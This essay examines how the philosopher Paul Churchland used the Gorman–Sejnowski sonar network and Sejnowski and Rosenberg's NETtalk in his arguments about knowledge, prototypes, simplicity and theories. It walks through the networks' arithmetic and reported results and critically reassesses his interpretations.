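# Paul Churchland's use of NETtalk, the sonar network and San Diego connectionism in arguing about minds

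## Churchland, the San Diego connectionists and how their networks work

Paul Churchland is a philosopher of mind and of science who taught for most of his career at the University of California, San Diego. From the late 1980s he used small artificial neural networks to argue about what knowledge, concepts and scientific theories are. He relied most on a network that distinguished the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks, and on NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. Both belong to connectionism, also called parallel distributed processing (PDP), a research program that explains mental abilities using networks of simple, neuron-like units. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist models of cognition*, trace the name to the program's central assumption that knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units.

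*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a Philosophy News essay by one of his former doctoral students, dates his turn to networks to about 1986. It also describes a loose division of labor in which he worked closer to network models while Patricia Churchland, his wife and frequent collaborator, worked closer to neurobiology.

### The sentential view

Churchland wanted to replace what he called the sentential view, that knowing and thinking consist of manipulating sentence-like representations by rules, with an account based on networks. On the sentential view, someone who believes that Mars is warmer than Venus has an inner representation structured much like that sentence, and reasoning means deriving some representations from others by their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a program that can derive "p" from any statement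 of the form "p and q", whatever p and q are about. The view owes much to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, and to the digital computer, which showed that a machine could follow such rules.

In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's work, McCauley (1993) sets out Churchland's complaints about folk psychology and about treating knowledge as sentences. Churchland argues that knowledge that fits into sentences is a small and rather unusual part of what people know, and that it leaves out most skills. Infants and animals, he points out, know things without language. He also objects that folk psychology explains little about sleep, memory, mental illness or differences in intelligence, and that it connects poorly with neuroscience.

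Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The explanation of action by belief and desire was never meant to account for sleep, so its failure to do so is a minor weakness at most. The point about infants and animals is more serious, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor had an answer to it. He held that the inner sentences need not be in English or any other spoken language, and that a creature could think in an inborn mental code before it could talk, or without ever talking. Churchland therefore had to offer a worked-out alternative as well as the observation that babies are clever.

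Defenders of the sentential view also had a reason for leaving the brain out of it. Different machines can run the same program, so (the argument went) the details of one machine, the brain included, reveal little about the program. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, answered that an explanation may hold for one species at a time. If a kind of learning in some animal just is a certain change in its synapses, the junctions between its neurons, then neuroscience has explained that learning in that animal, whatever a silicon device might do. (The Churchland here is Patricia.)

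A more aggressive objection was that Churchland's position refuted itself, because someone who denies that there are beliefs can hardly believe the denial or mean anything by stating it. According to McCauley, Churchland replied that the objection assumes a theory of meaning rooted in folk psychology, which is what is in dispute. That seems a fair answer to a quick refutation, but he still has to explain what people have instead of sentence-like beliefs.

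In *Churchland on Connectionism*, Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley (2012) find the same two steps in Churchland's arguments across the philosophy of mind, epistemology, the philosophy of science and ethics. He first traces a field's troubles to its assumption that it studies propositions and inferences, and then redescribes the field in terms of networks. The second step depends on what real networks can do, and the evidence for that comes from the people who built them.

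### From the cerebellum to "On the Nature of Theories"

By his own account, which Laakso and colleagues repeat, Churchland came to networks around 1983 through a 1979 paper by the neuroscientists Andras Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás. They modeled the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, and concluded that "the internal language of the brain is vectorial". A vector is an ordered list of numbers. They proposed that the cerebellum takes in one vector, as a pattern of firing rates, and puts out another.

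Churchland built on this in "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology", published in *Mind* in 1986. In the text that Leitl (1997) transcribed for a mailing list in *Paul M. Churchland cot'd (II)*, the main example is an imaginary crab with two swiveling eyes and one jointed arm. When both eyes fix on a piece of food, their two angles give a point on a plane. The arm's two angles give a point on another plane. To grasp what it sees, the crab must turn each point on the first plane into the right point on the second.

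Converting eye angles to arm angles takes complicated trigonometry, but Churchland suggested that the crab need not do any. If one sheet of nerve fibers maps the eye angles, a second sheet beneath it maps the arm angles, and the upper sheet has grown stretched and squeezed as the formula requires, then short vertical fibers between the sheets will connect each eye position to the correct arm position. He called this a state-space sandwich. He thought it would produce a movement in under ten milliseconds and would get worse gradually, rather than fail outright, as cells died.

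Churchland admitted that he could "cite not a single cerebral area" known to work this way. His best biological case was the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes toward a sudden flash or movement. Researchers had decoded both its upper and its lower map.

A flat sheet has only two dimensions, but a real limb has more than two joints. Churchland went back to the cerebellum for the general case. In the part of the paper found in Leitl (1997), *Paul M. Churchland cot'd (III)*, four input fibers carry firing rates a, b, c and d to three output cells. Each cell multiplies every incoming rate by the strength of the synapse it arrives at, then adds up the results. The twelve synaptic strengths turn a list of four numbers into a list of three. Mathematicians call this multiplying a vector by a matrix, and it works just as well with thousands of fibers.

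This does not explain where the twelve strengths come from. The transcribed text points to back-propagation, a learning procedure that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in 1986. It is uncertain whether the remark appeared in the *Mind* version, since Churchland reprinted the paper in his 1989 collection *A Neurocomputational Perspective* and Leitl does not say which version he copied.

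The same collection contains "On the Nature of Theories", the essay in which the sonar network and NETtalk replace the crab as Churchland's examples. It appeared again in 1990 in volume 14 of the *Minnesota Studies in the Philosophy of Science*. Savage (1990), in *Scientific theories*, explains that the volume came out of an institute held in Minnesota between fall 1985 and spring 1987 on whether the philosophy of science had reached a new consensus. This setting helps to explain why Churchland, who had begun with how an animal reaches for food, was now offering philosophers of science a rival account of what a theory is.

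### The San Diego circle

*Mind-Brain Reduction* (Churchland, 1982) still gave Patricia Churchland's address as the University of Manitoba. She and Paul Churchland moved to San Diego in 1984. Rumelhart, a psychologist, had taught there since 1967, and with James McClelland he led the PDP research group, whose two volumes of models and methods, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, came out in 1986. By then McClelland had left for Carnegie Mellon University, where Hinton also worked, and Rumelhart went to Stanford in 1987. Rumelhart and Paul Churchland therefore shared a campus for only about three years, but in those years Churchland changed his mind about what to put in place of sentences.

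Jeffrey Elman and Garrison Cottrell stayed longer. Elman, who studied language, had arrived in 1977 and later trained networks on sequences of words. Cottrell came as a postdoctoral researcher after finishing his doctorate in 1985 and joined the computer science faculty in 1987. His face-recognition networks became a favorite example of Churchland's in the 1990s. He also co-wrote the chapter on Churchland's connectionism, so that chapter is an insider's account.

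Terrence Sejnowski matters most here, but he was at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore when he built NETtalk with Charles Rosenberg and the sonar network with R. Paul Gorman. The papers on the two networks date from 1987 and 1988. He did not move to San Diego until the end of the decade, and his 1990 article with Patricia Churchland still lists him at Johns Hopkins. A later profile from the National Academies Press lists him at the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Diego.

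The contacts predated the move, as Sejnowski, Hinton and Pellionisz had all given Patricia Churchland ideas or advice for her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* treats the book as a major turning point in philosophers' interest in the brain. "San Diego connectionism" is a reasonable name for this group of people, who read and helped one another, but the two networks Paul Churchland used as examples were not built in San Diego. Their makers had designed neither network to test a philosophical claim. Churchland was interpreting finished results, so his interpretation must be checked against what the makers measured.

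### A three-layer network, step by step

NETtalk and the sonar network have the same basic design. A layer of input units receives a coded example, such as the loudness of an echo at various frequencies. Each input unit connects to every unit in a middle layer, and each of those connects to every unit in an output layer, whose activity is the network's answer. The middle units are called hidden units because they have no direct contact with anything outside the network. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how much one unit's activity raises or lowers another's.

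Churchland's sample input for such a network is the list (.5, .3, .9, .2), the activity of four input units. Take one hidden unit and give its four incoming connections the invented weights .8, −.6, .5 and −1.0. The unit first multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

(.5 × .8) + (.3 × −.6) + (.9 × .5) + (.2 × −1.0) = .40 − .18 + .45 − .20 = .47

So far this is the cerebellum model again. The unit then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, which squeezes any number, however large or small, into the range between 0 and 1. The usual formula is 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), where e is about 2.718. A sum of zero gives .5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1 and a large negative sum nearly 0. Here .47 gives about .615, and that is the hidden unit's activity. (Modelers usually also give each unit an adjustable threshold, which this example leaves out.)

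The middle layer would be useless without the curve. If units only multiplied and added, two layers of weights in a row would amount to a single matrix, and a network with no hidden units could do the same job. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with no hidden units cannot even learn to switch its output on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input by itself would have to push the output over its threshold, so both together would push it further over. A hidden unit that responds only when both inputs are on can cancel that push.

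Hidden units were difficult to train. The trainer knows the right answer for an output unit and can correct its weights directly, but no one knows in advance what a hidden unit should do. Back-propagation avoids this problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error at the output, then adjusting the weight to reduce that error.

In the same example, a single output unit reaches .6 when the right answer is 1, so the error is .4. Multiplying the error by the slope of the S-curve at that point (.6 × .4 = .24) gives an error signal of .096. If the connection from the hidden unit to this output has a weight of .5, the hidden unit's share of the error is .096 × .5 times the slope of its own curve (.615 × .385, or about .237), which is roughly .011. Each incoming weight then changes by that share times the input it carried. The weight that carried .9 rises by about .010, and the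 one that carried .2 rises by about .002. A further number, the learning rate, normally scales all these changes, and here it is 1.

After this one correction the four weights are about .806, −.597, .510 and −.998, and the same input now produces a hidden-unit activation of .619, up from .615. A computer makes small corrections like this to every weight, going through the training examples many times, until the errors are small or stop shrinking.

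Thomas and McClelland report that most researchers find back-propagation biologically implausible because it sends error signals backward along the same connections that carry activity forward. They add that some modelers have recovered the needed signals from separate return connections, which the brain has in large numbers. Back-propagation may then be a simplified version of some more realistic process in the brain, though nothing in the procedure itself supports that hope.

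### Two spaces

Churchland's philosophical vocabulary comes from describing this arithmetic geometrically. Suppose the network has three hidden units and the sample input drives them to .615, .2 and .9. That list is the layer's activation vector. Its numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. Each input gives a point in this space, and two inputs that affect the hidden units in similar ways give points that are close together. With fifty hidden units the space has fifty axes and nobody can picture it, but distance still means the same thing.

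A network with four input units, three hidden units and one output unit has fifteen connections, so its weights can be represented as a single point in a weight space with fifteen axes. Training moves this point, but presenting a new example without training does not. The correction worked out above shifted it slightly along the four axes that belong to our hidden unit and along some others. If error is pictured as height, training is a walk downhill that may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest one. The weights also determine where every input lands in activation space, so each step in weight space rearranges those points. Over many steps, inputs that call for different answers move apart, and activation space becomes divided into regions that the network treats differently, a division Churchland called a partition.

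Two networks can start from different random weights, finish training at distant points in weight space, and still partition their activation spaces in much the same way. McCauley quotes Churchland as applying this to people, who he says react alike because their partitions are alike, even though their individual synapses are not. But Churchland also held that partitions cannot explain how concepts change over time, and that explaining this requires the weights. McCauley rightly sees a tension between these claims. Hardly any two people share any knowledge if knowledge is a setting of weights. They can share a great deal if it is a partition, but then two people with the same knowledge may learn quite different things from the same new experience.

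## The sonar network: what it learned and what Churchland drew from it

In 1988 Gorman, who worked at the technology center of the aerospace company Allied-Signal, and Sejnowski published "Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets". They trained networks to use sonar echoes to tell a metal cylinder from a rock of roughly the same shape, then examined what the hidden units were doing. In "On the Nature of Theories", his essay in the volume Savage edited, Churchland drew conclusions from the result about what knowledge is, what the network had learned to detect, and why scientists are right to prefer simple theories.

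### The experiment

The cylinder and the rock lay on a sandy bottom, and the researchers aimed a chirp of rising frequency at them. A later engineering paper that reuses the data, *Evolving Deep Neural Network by Customized Moth Flame Optimization Algorithm* (2023), gives the size of both objects as five feet. It adds that Gorman and Sejnowski kept 208 of some 1,200 echoes, chosen by how far the signal stood out from the noise. The cylinder produced 111 of the 208 and the rock produced 97.

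The fullest public account of the procedure is *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description that the computer scientist Scott Fahlman maintained for a collection of test problems. Each echo became a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band. Because the chirp rose in frequency, the higher bands also came later in time. The networks had 60 input units and two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Gorman and Sejnowski put 0, 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hidden units between the inputs and outputs. In the networks with no hidden units, every input unit connected directly to both outputs.

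They first divided the echoes at random into 13 sets of 16, trained the network on 12 sets and tested it on the other, and repeated this until they had tested it on every set. Some of the divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test set held echoes from angles that were scarce in training. So they then used 104 echoes for training and 104 for testing, with both halves meant to cover all the angles.

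| Hidden units | Connections | Random splits, new echoes (% right) | Balanced split, training echoes (% right) | Balanced split, new echoes (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 124 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 186 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 372 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 744 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 1,488 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

The 90.4 percent is the figure people remember, and it makes the network look a little better than it was. Gorman and Sejnowski had no detailed record of the angles, so they grouped the echoes by how similar their 60 numbers were and divided each group between the training and test sets. A typical test echo therefore closely resembled some of the training echoes. The network did worse with random splits, even though they gave it 192 echoes to learn from instead of 104.

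Even so, the network did more than look up the closest match. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar training echo, got 82.7 percent. Gorman and Sejnowski found that the network's hidden units had learned to respond to echo features much like those that human listeners reported using.

Three trained listeners each classified 100 of the 208 echoes. They scored between 88 and 97 percent, averaging about 91. The comparable score for the network is the nearly 100 percent it reached on its training echoes, since nobody tested the listeners on echoes that were new to them. The listeners may have had an advantage, because the sounds they heard could contain information missing from the 60 numbers given to the network.

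### Churchland's version

Churchland describes a network that learns to distinguish the echoes of explosive mines from those of rocks. He presents it as something a submarine crew in mined waters would like to have. The network has 13 input units, 7 hidden units and 2 output units, and so 105 weights (13 × 7 plus 7 × 2). Churchland told his readers that his account was highly simplified.

Reducing the 60 inputs to 13 is harmless for most of Churchland's purposes, since the arithmetic is the same and the smaller diagram is easier to follow. Calling the cylinder a mine also does little harm, and the data files themselves use the names "mines" and "rocks". The small number of weights is more misleading because it makes the network look simpler than it was, which matters for Churchland's later argument about simplicity. The best real network had 744 connections and 104 training echoes, about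 seven connections per echo, so it had plenty of room to memorize them.

Two other changes affect the argument more. Churchland's mines come "of various sizes", so his network seems to have learned what a whole class of objects has in common. The real network was trained on echoes from one cylinder and one rock. Churchland also describes sonar operators as never matching the network's performance. The network did beat the listeners' average on the training echoes. There is no human score on new echoes to compare with the network's 90.4 percent, though the best listener's 97 percent is well above it.

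### Weights, partitions and prototypes

Churchland's first conclusion was that knowledge can consist of a setting of weights. Nobody gave the network a rule for recognizing metal cylinders, and no unit or weight holds a sentence about them. Training partitioned the hidden units' activation space into a cylinder region and a rock region. Churchland placed a prototype, a point or small area that stands for the typical case, near the center of each region. On this account, the network recognizes a new echo because the echo's activation vector lands close to one prototype and far from the other.

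The sonar network shows that such a thing is possible. It classifies echoes it was not trained on, and does so more accurately than a lookup of stored examples, though training changed only its weights. Churchland thought that skills make up most of what people know, so the network is a reasonable place for him to start, although someone might deny that so narrow a skill counts as knowledge.

The prototypes are harder to find in the experiment. Because each output unit works from a weighted sum, the boundary where the two outputs are equal is flat: a line if there are two hidden units, a plane if there are three. An output unit responds most strongly at the corner farthest from this boundary, not at the middle of its region. So the network does not compute or use a central point, though an observer can calculate one by averaging the activation vectors of all the cylinder echoes, and the average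 will be informative if the echoes do bunch around it.

There is also reason to doubt that the network's activation patterns for each object all cluster around one point. If the network had a single prototype of the cylinder that held for every angle, it should have classified echoes from unfamiliar angles with little difficulty. Its poor results on some of the random splits suggest that it recognized the two objects from a collection of separate views. Churchland could allow several prototypes for each object, which would fit the results better, but the more he allows, the closer his account comes to describing a store of remembered examples.

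In *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task* (2009), Torres-Moreno and the physicist Mirta Gordon showed that all 208 echoes are linearly separable, a result they had first reported in 1998. If each echo is a point in a space with 60 axes, one for each input number, a single flat boundary puts every cylinder echo on one side and every rock echo on the other. One unit with 60 weights and a threshold can therefore classify all the echoes correctly without a hidden layer.

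With 60 axes, there are a great many ways to place a flat boundary. If 104 points with no special alignment were labeled "cylinder" or "rock" by coin toss, a flat boundary could still separate the two labels about 96 times in 100. It is therefore unsurprising that either half of the data is separable by itself. For 208 points labeled this way, the chance is less than one in a billion, so the separability of the whole set reflects a real and rather simple difference between the two objects' echoes.

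A single unit can distinguish these echoes, so Churchland cannot argue that the distinction was too subtle for anything but a partitioned hidden layer. Because a single unit has no hidden activation space in which to form prototypes, a network's success at sorting the echoes is not by itself evidence that it has prototypes of anything.

The hidden layer still seems to have helped the network classify new echoes, which is what Churchland needs it to do. Torres-Moreno and Gordon found the boundary for the full set only by using all 208 echoes, which left none for a test. When they trained a single unit on one half of the echoes, it fitted that half perfectly but misclassified 20 of the other 104, or 19 percent. When they swapped the halves, it misclassified 24, or 23 percent. Gorman and Sejnowski's network with twelve hidden units got about ten wrong out of 104.

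The result also changes the meaning of the first row in the table. Gorman and Sejnowski's network without hidden units got only 79.3 percent of its training echoes right, although a setting of its weights existed that would have got them all. Hasenjäger and Ritter (1999), in *Perceptron Learning Revisited*, called the separability of the data somewhat surprising because earlier single-layer networks trained by a similar error-correcting rule had failed to separate even the training echoes. The low score came from how the network learned rather than from a limit on what it could represent. An account that identifies knowledge with a setting of weights has to deal with the fact that a good setting may exist that training never reaches.

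### Metal, or one piece of metal?

Churchland held that the network's partition corresponded to an objective difference in the world, the one between metal and nonmetal. Gorman and Sejnowski were more careful and suggested only that the material of the objects might matter.

We cannot tell from the data whether the network learned to distinguish cylinders from rocks in general or only one particular cylinder from one particular rock. In both training and testing, every cylinder echo came from the same cylinder and every rock echo from the same rock. The 90.4 percent score therefore measures how well the network classified new echoes from two familiar objects. Testing whether it had learned the general difference would require echoes from other cylinders and rocks.

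The metal cylinder and the rock differed in more than material. The rock was only roughly cylindrical, and its surface was presumably rougher. According to *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the cylinder's echoes also spanned 90 degrees and the rock's 180. The network could have used any of these differences, or several at once, and its scores would look the same.

In *Aspect-independent sonar recognition of cylinders using dolphin-like signals* (1996), Au, Shizumura and colleagues reported a better controlled comparison. They collected echoes from four cylinders with the same length and outer diameter: stainless steel filled with water, aluminum filled with water, aluminum filled with foam, and coral rock pebbles set in epoxy. A combination of three networks identified the cylinders more than 90 percent of the time when trained on echoes taken at angles 4 degrees apart. Since the cylinders had the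 same size and overall shape, the echoes evidently carried information about what they were made of.

That makes Churchland's reading more plausible, but the study also raises a new difficulty for it. Its networks distinguished two aluminum cylinders that differed only in their filling. The difference between metal and nonmetal is therefore just one of several that an echo can reveal, and nothing about training on a single pair of objects would make a network rely on that one. Au and colleagues also had only one object of each kind, and accuracy fell to about 80 percent when the training echoes were 10 degrees apart, so familiar angles mattered here as well. A proper test of the metal claim would train a network on many metal and many stone objects of mixed shapes, then test it on objects that were not in the training set.

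Even if the network passed that test, sorting metal from nonmetal might not amount to having a concept of metal. The philosopher Jay F. Rosenberg later questioned whether it does, using the example of a magnetized screwdriver.

### Simplicity and surplus hidden units

Philosophers of science mostly agree that scientists prefer simple theories, but they have struggled to explain why a simple theory should be more likely to be right. Churchland thought networks supplied an explanation, and he credited Sejnowski with the point behind it. A network with more hidden units than it needs can give each training example its own small region. It then does perfectly in training but badly on new examples, because it hasn't found anything the training examples share. A network with fewer hidden units can't do this and must find what the examples have in common. Simplicity would then be more than a matter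 of taste or convenience. It would be an epistemic virtue, one that makes a theory more likely to be correct about new cases.

The sonar network, which Churchland chose as his example, gives little support to his claim that too many hidden units make a network worse at classifying new cases. Going from 12 to 24 hidden units doubled the number of connections, and accuracy on new echoes fell from 84.7 to 84.5 percent on the random splits and from 90.4 to 89.2 percent on the balanced one. The larger drop is about one echo in 104, which is less than the ordinary variation between training runs. Up to 12 units, every increase improved accuracy. Churchland's claim could still be true of other networks, or of this one with hundreds of hidden units.

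In their early runs, Torres-Moreno and Gordon needed two hidden units to fit the training half without errors, and those two units did worse on new echoes than a single unit did, which is the effect Churchland described. But they later found a single unit that fitted the same half perfectly, and it made about twice as many mistakes on new echoes as Gorman and Sejnowski's network with twelve hidden units. Following the advice to take the smallest network that fits the data would have meant choosing the worse of these two.

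Churchland's argument still has a respectable theory behind it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set it out for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. (Occam's razor is the preference for simplicity.) The theory concerns the whole class of models that a learning method can choose from. For a neural network, this class is everything it could compute under any setting of its weights. A class has high capacity if it can fit almost any set of examples, whatever their labels, and a network's capacity is related to how many weights it has. The central theorem is that if training and test cases come independently from the same source, and the capacity is low enough for the number of examples, then a model's error in training is very probably close to its error on new cases.

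But this theorem supports less than Churchland wanted. It guarantees that a small enough network will not do much worse on new cases than in training. A network with surplus hidden units loses that guarantee but may still generalize well. A small network can also be inaccurate despite the guarantee, because it can do equally badly on old and new cases. Gorman and Sejnowski's network without hidden units came fairly close to this, scoring 79.3 percent in training and 73.1 percent on new echoes.

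Very large networks have since done well on new examples even where the guarantee does not apply. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained models of increasing size on handwritten digits. As the models grew, their errors on new digits first fell and then rose, as Churchland would expect. The errors peaked at about the size where a model first had enough adjustable numbers to fit its training examples exactly. Beyond that size they fell again, often below their earlier minimum. The paper calls this curve double descent. One of its examples was a network with a single hidden layer, the same design as the sonar network. It was trained on 4,000 digits, and by the paper's formula its errors peaked at around fifty hidden units.

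Their rule of thumb puts the peak where the number of weights and thresholds equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For the balanced sonar split that is 104 × 2, or 208, which falls between the totals for networks with three and six hidden units. The table shows no dip in accuracy there. This is not very surprising, since Gorman and Sejnowski stopped training after 300 passes and counted small errors as zero. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the general point that double descent is no longer expected when training stops early. Still, if the rule applies even roughly, the best sonar network was well above the size at which Churchland's argument predicts trouble.

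Belkin and colleagues proposed that when many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly, the usual training methods tend to find one that gives a smooth function. A larger network has more such settings, so the best available fit can be smoother. When they fitted curves to ten data points, a model with 4,000 components produced a visibly smoother curve than one with 40, and the overall size of its weights was less than a quarter of the smaller model's. They described choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor.

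Churchland might welcome this, since it makes simplicity useful after all. But he measured simplicity by counting hidden units, and by that count the better model here is the more complicated one. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this change in what "simplicity" means hides a gap. The classical theorem connects the simplicity of a class of models with success on new cases. They argue that no such theorem connects the smoothness of a single model with success, and that calling smoothness "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method. If they are right, Churchland has to choose between the classical notion, which has a proof but does not rule out large networks, and smoothness, which fits large networks but lacks a proof.

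Some researchers think double descent threatens the preference for simple models less than it first appeared to. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that it is compatible with the preference for simpler models built into Bayesian statistics, which weighs models by their probability given the data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* traces the effect partly to measuring complexity by the number of parameters, which may be a poor measure for networks. Both arguments defend simplicity in general but not Churchland's version of it, because counting hidden units is very nearly counting parameters.

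Churchland could hardly have known this in 1989. Double descent had no name then, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates its first appearance to about that time, in work by the physicist Manfred Opper. The paper also notes that it occurs in simple linear models. But the sonar scores, published in 1988, already showed that a network with 1,488 connections, trained on 104 echoes, did about as well on new echoes as one half its size.

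## NETtalk: pronunciation without stated rules

NETtalk had to turn English spelling into speech, whereas the sonar network only had to tell two objects apart. The right sound for a letter depends on the letters around it and sometimes only on custom. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have", and the vowel in "read" depends on the tense. Commercial systems of the 1980s stored a list of common and irregular words and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described a network that learned the task from examples, without a list or rules, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987).

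### From letters to sounds

NETtalk took in seven letters at a time and produced a phoneme, an elementary speech sound, for the middle one, using the three letters on either side as context. The text then moved along by one letter. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, for a total of 203. In each group of 29, 26 units stood for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one was on at a time. The standard version had 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for every unit.

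Twenty-one of the output units stood for articulatory features rather than phonemes. These features describe a sound by how the mouth makes it. The "b" in "bet", for example, is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), labial (the lips make it) and a stop (they block the air completely). The other five output units marked stress and syllable boundaries. Since an output could fall between the codes of several phonemes, the researchers took the phoneme with the nearest code, measured by angle, as the network's answer. DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesizer, then spoke the resulting string of phonemes, bypassing its own letter-to-sound stage.

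Training required one phoneme for each letter, but English spelling does not always match letters to sounds one for one. The researchers used a placeholder for silent letters and for the extra letter in groups such as "ph", so "phone" became "f-on-". *NetTalk Corpus*, a description that Fahlman maintained in the same collection as the sonar data, reports that creating and testing the word list took about 250 person-hours. Nobody gave NETtalk pronunciation rules, but people had done a good deal of phonetic analysis before its training began.

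### How often it was right

The scores below are the percentages of letters for which the network produced the correct phoneme or placeholder. The last column raises each score to the sixth power, which gives the chance of getting a six-phoneme word entirely right if errors are independent.

| Training | Test | Phonemes right (%) | Six-phoneme words right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of a child's speech | Same words | 95 | 74 |
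| 1,024 words of a child's speech | Next 439 words from the same child | 78 | 23 |
| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | Same words | 82 | 30 |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | Same words | 98 | 89 |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | Dictionary of 20,012 words | 77 | 21 |
| The same network after five passes through the dictionary | Same dictionary | 90 | 53 |
| 18,000 dictionary words, eleven-letter window | The other 2,000 words | 92 | 61 |

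In *On the nature of theories* (1989), Churchland wrote that the trained network made "only rare and minor errors". Calling the errors minor is fair, since NETtalk often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these", but a well-trained version seldom replaced a consonant with a vowel. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg judged its speech quite intelligible overall.

"Rare" is harder to defend. At 90 percent accuracy per phoneme, nearly half of all six-phoneme words would contain a mistake. The true proportion was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in irregular words, but mistakes would still be far from rare. The network also scored that 90 percent on words it had just been trained on five times. The fairest measure of generalization is the 92 percent in the last row, which Sejnowski obtained in later, unpublished experiments. In the 1987 paper, the network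 got more than a fifth of the phonemes in new words wrong.

The third row gives the score for a simpler network without hidden units, which got 82 percent correct. In that network, each letter in the window adds its own fixed contribution to each output feature, so combinations of letters have no further effect. Adding the hidden layer cut the errors from 18 in 100 to 2, but both scores are for words the networks had practiced. The most common English words are also among the most irregular, so part of the gain may have come from memorizing exceptions.

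Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg argued that their networks were too small to have memorized the dictionary. They damaged the weights in an experiment and estimated from the results that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. The standard network could therefore store about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took up nearly 2,000,000. This argument works for the dictionary but not for the 1,000 common words. At the dictionary's rate of about 100 bits per word, those words would need 100,000 bits or fewer, and the network with 120 hidden units had nearly 28,000 weights, or about 110,000 bits. That network could have memorized the words it was trained on, so only its performance on other words shows that it did more than memorize.

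### The vowel and consonant split

Early in training, NETtalk produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. It learned the distinction between vowels and consonants first, and the researchers later found that this was also the clearest distinction in its hidden units.

They analyzed a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95 percent accuracy on the common words. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in English, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the hidden layer's activation vectors over every occurrence in the training words. This gave them 79 points in an activation space with 80 axes. A clustering program then joined the closest points into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until everything belonged to a single tree. The top branch of the tree separated all the vowels from all the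 consonants. Below that, the vowels were grouped mainly by letter, and the consonants more by sound.

A clustering program will make a tree out of any set of points, even random ones. This tree is interesting because its branches make sense to a linguist and because they recurred when the researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The networks' final weights were completely different, and no hidden unit in one could be matched with a unit in another, but the three trees were the same apart from details.

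Churchland's conclusion that a network can recover the structure of English speech without explicit rules overstates the result for the vowels. The tree grouped the various sounds of "a" by their shared letter, although they do not sound much alike. The network had learned how English spelling relates to English speech, rather than the structure of the speech itself.

The split between vowels and consonants may also have come from the output code, which already contained it. Three of the 21 feature units marked whether the tongue is high, medium or low, and they came on for vowels but not for consonants. (The exception was a special symbol for the "o" in "one", which combines a "w" with a vowel.) Other units, such as those for stops and nasals, were for consonants. The five remaining output units also separated the two groups, since the correct answers put stress marks on vowels and arrows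 on consonants. So whenever the network treated a vowel as a consonant, it got several outputs wrong at once, and back-propagation adjusted the weights to reduce those errors. The agreement among the three networks does not rule this out, because all three learned from the same code.

The output code does not explain everything. The network had to learn which letters call for vowel sounds and when, because the input code made every letter equally different from every other and so gave no hint of which were vowels. The grouping of vowels by letter cannot have come from the output features, and the tree does not simply copy the distances between output codes. The same units recorded where the mouth makes a consonant and how far forward it makes a vowel, so "b" differs from "s" by five features but from the vowel in "Pete" by only four. A tree built from these features alone might have been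 less tidy.

A direct test would give each phoneme its own output unit, so that all phonemes were equally far apart, leave out the stress marks, and rerun the cluster analysis. If the vowels and consonants still separated, the split would have come from patterns in English spelling. In the original experiment, NETtalk learned which letters spell vowels, but the target outputs used to train it already distinguished vowels from consonants.

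### A theory as a point in weight space

Churchland also used these networks to explain what a theory is. In his view, a person's global theory, their whole conception of the world, is a single point in weight space, meaning one particular setting of all the synapses in the brain. This seems an odd choice after NETtalk, where three networks at distant points in that space divided up English spelling in nearly the same way. The shared partition looks like a much better candidate for what the networks had learned.

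Churchland preferred weights to partitions because partitions cannot explain how learning changes concepts. That is a good reason to use weights to explain how theories change, but a weaker reason to think that the weights are the theory. Two students may learn different things from the same lecture even if they held the same theory of gravity beforehand.

Even if learning is what matters, a single point in weight space is too specific to be a theory. Suppose two of NETtalk's hidden units swap places, along with all their connections. The network is now at a different point, but it still gives the same output for every input, and back-propagation will train it in exactly the same way as before. The number of ways to order eighty hidden units has 119 digits, and each order gives a separate point. Churchland could treat all these points as one theory, but then a theory is a large family of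 points.

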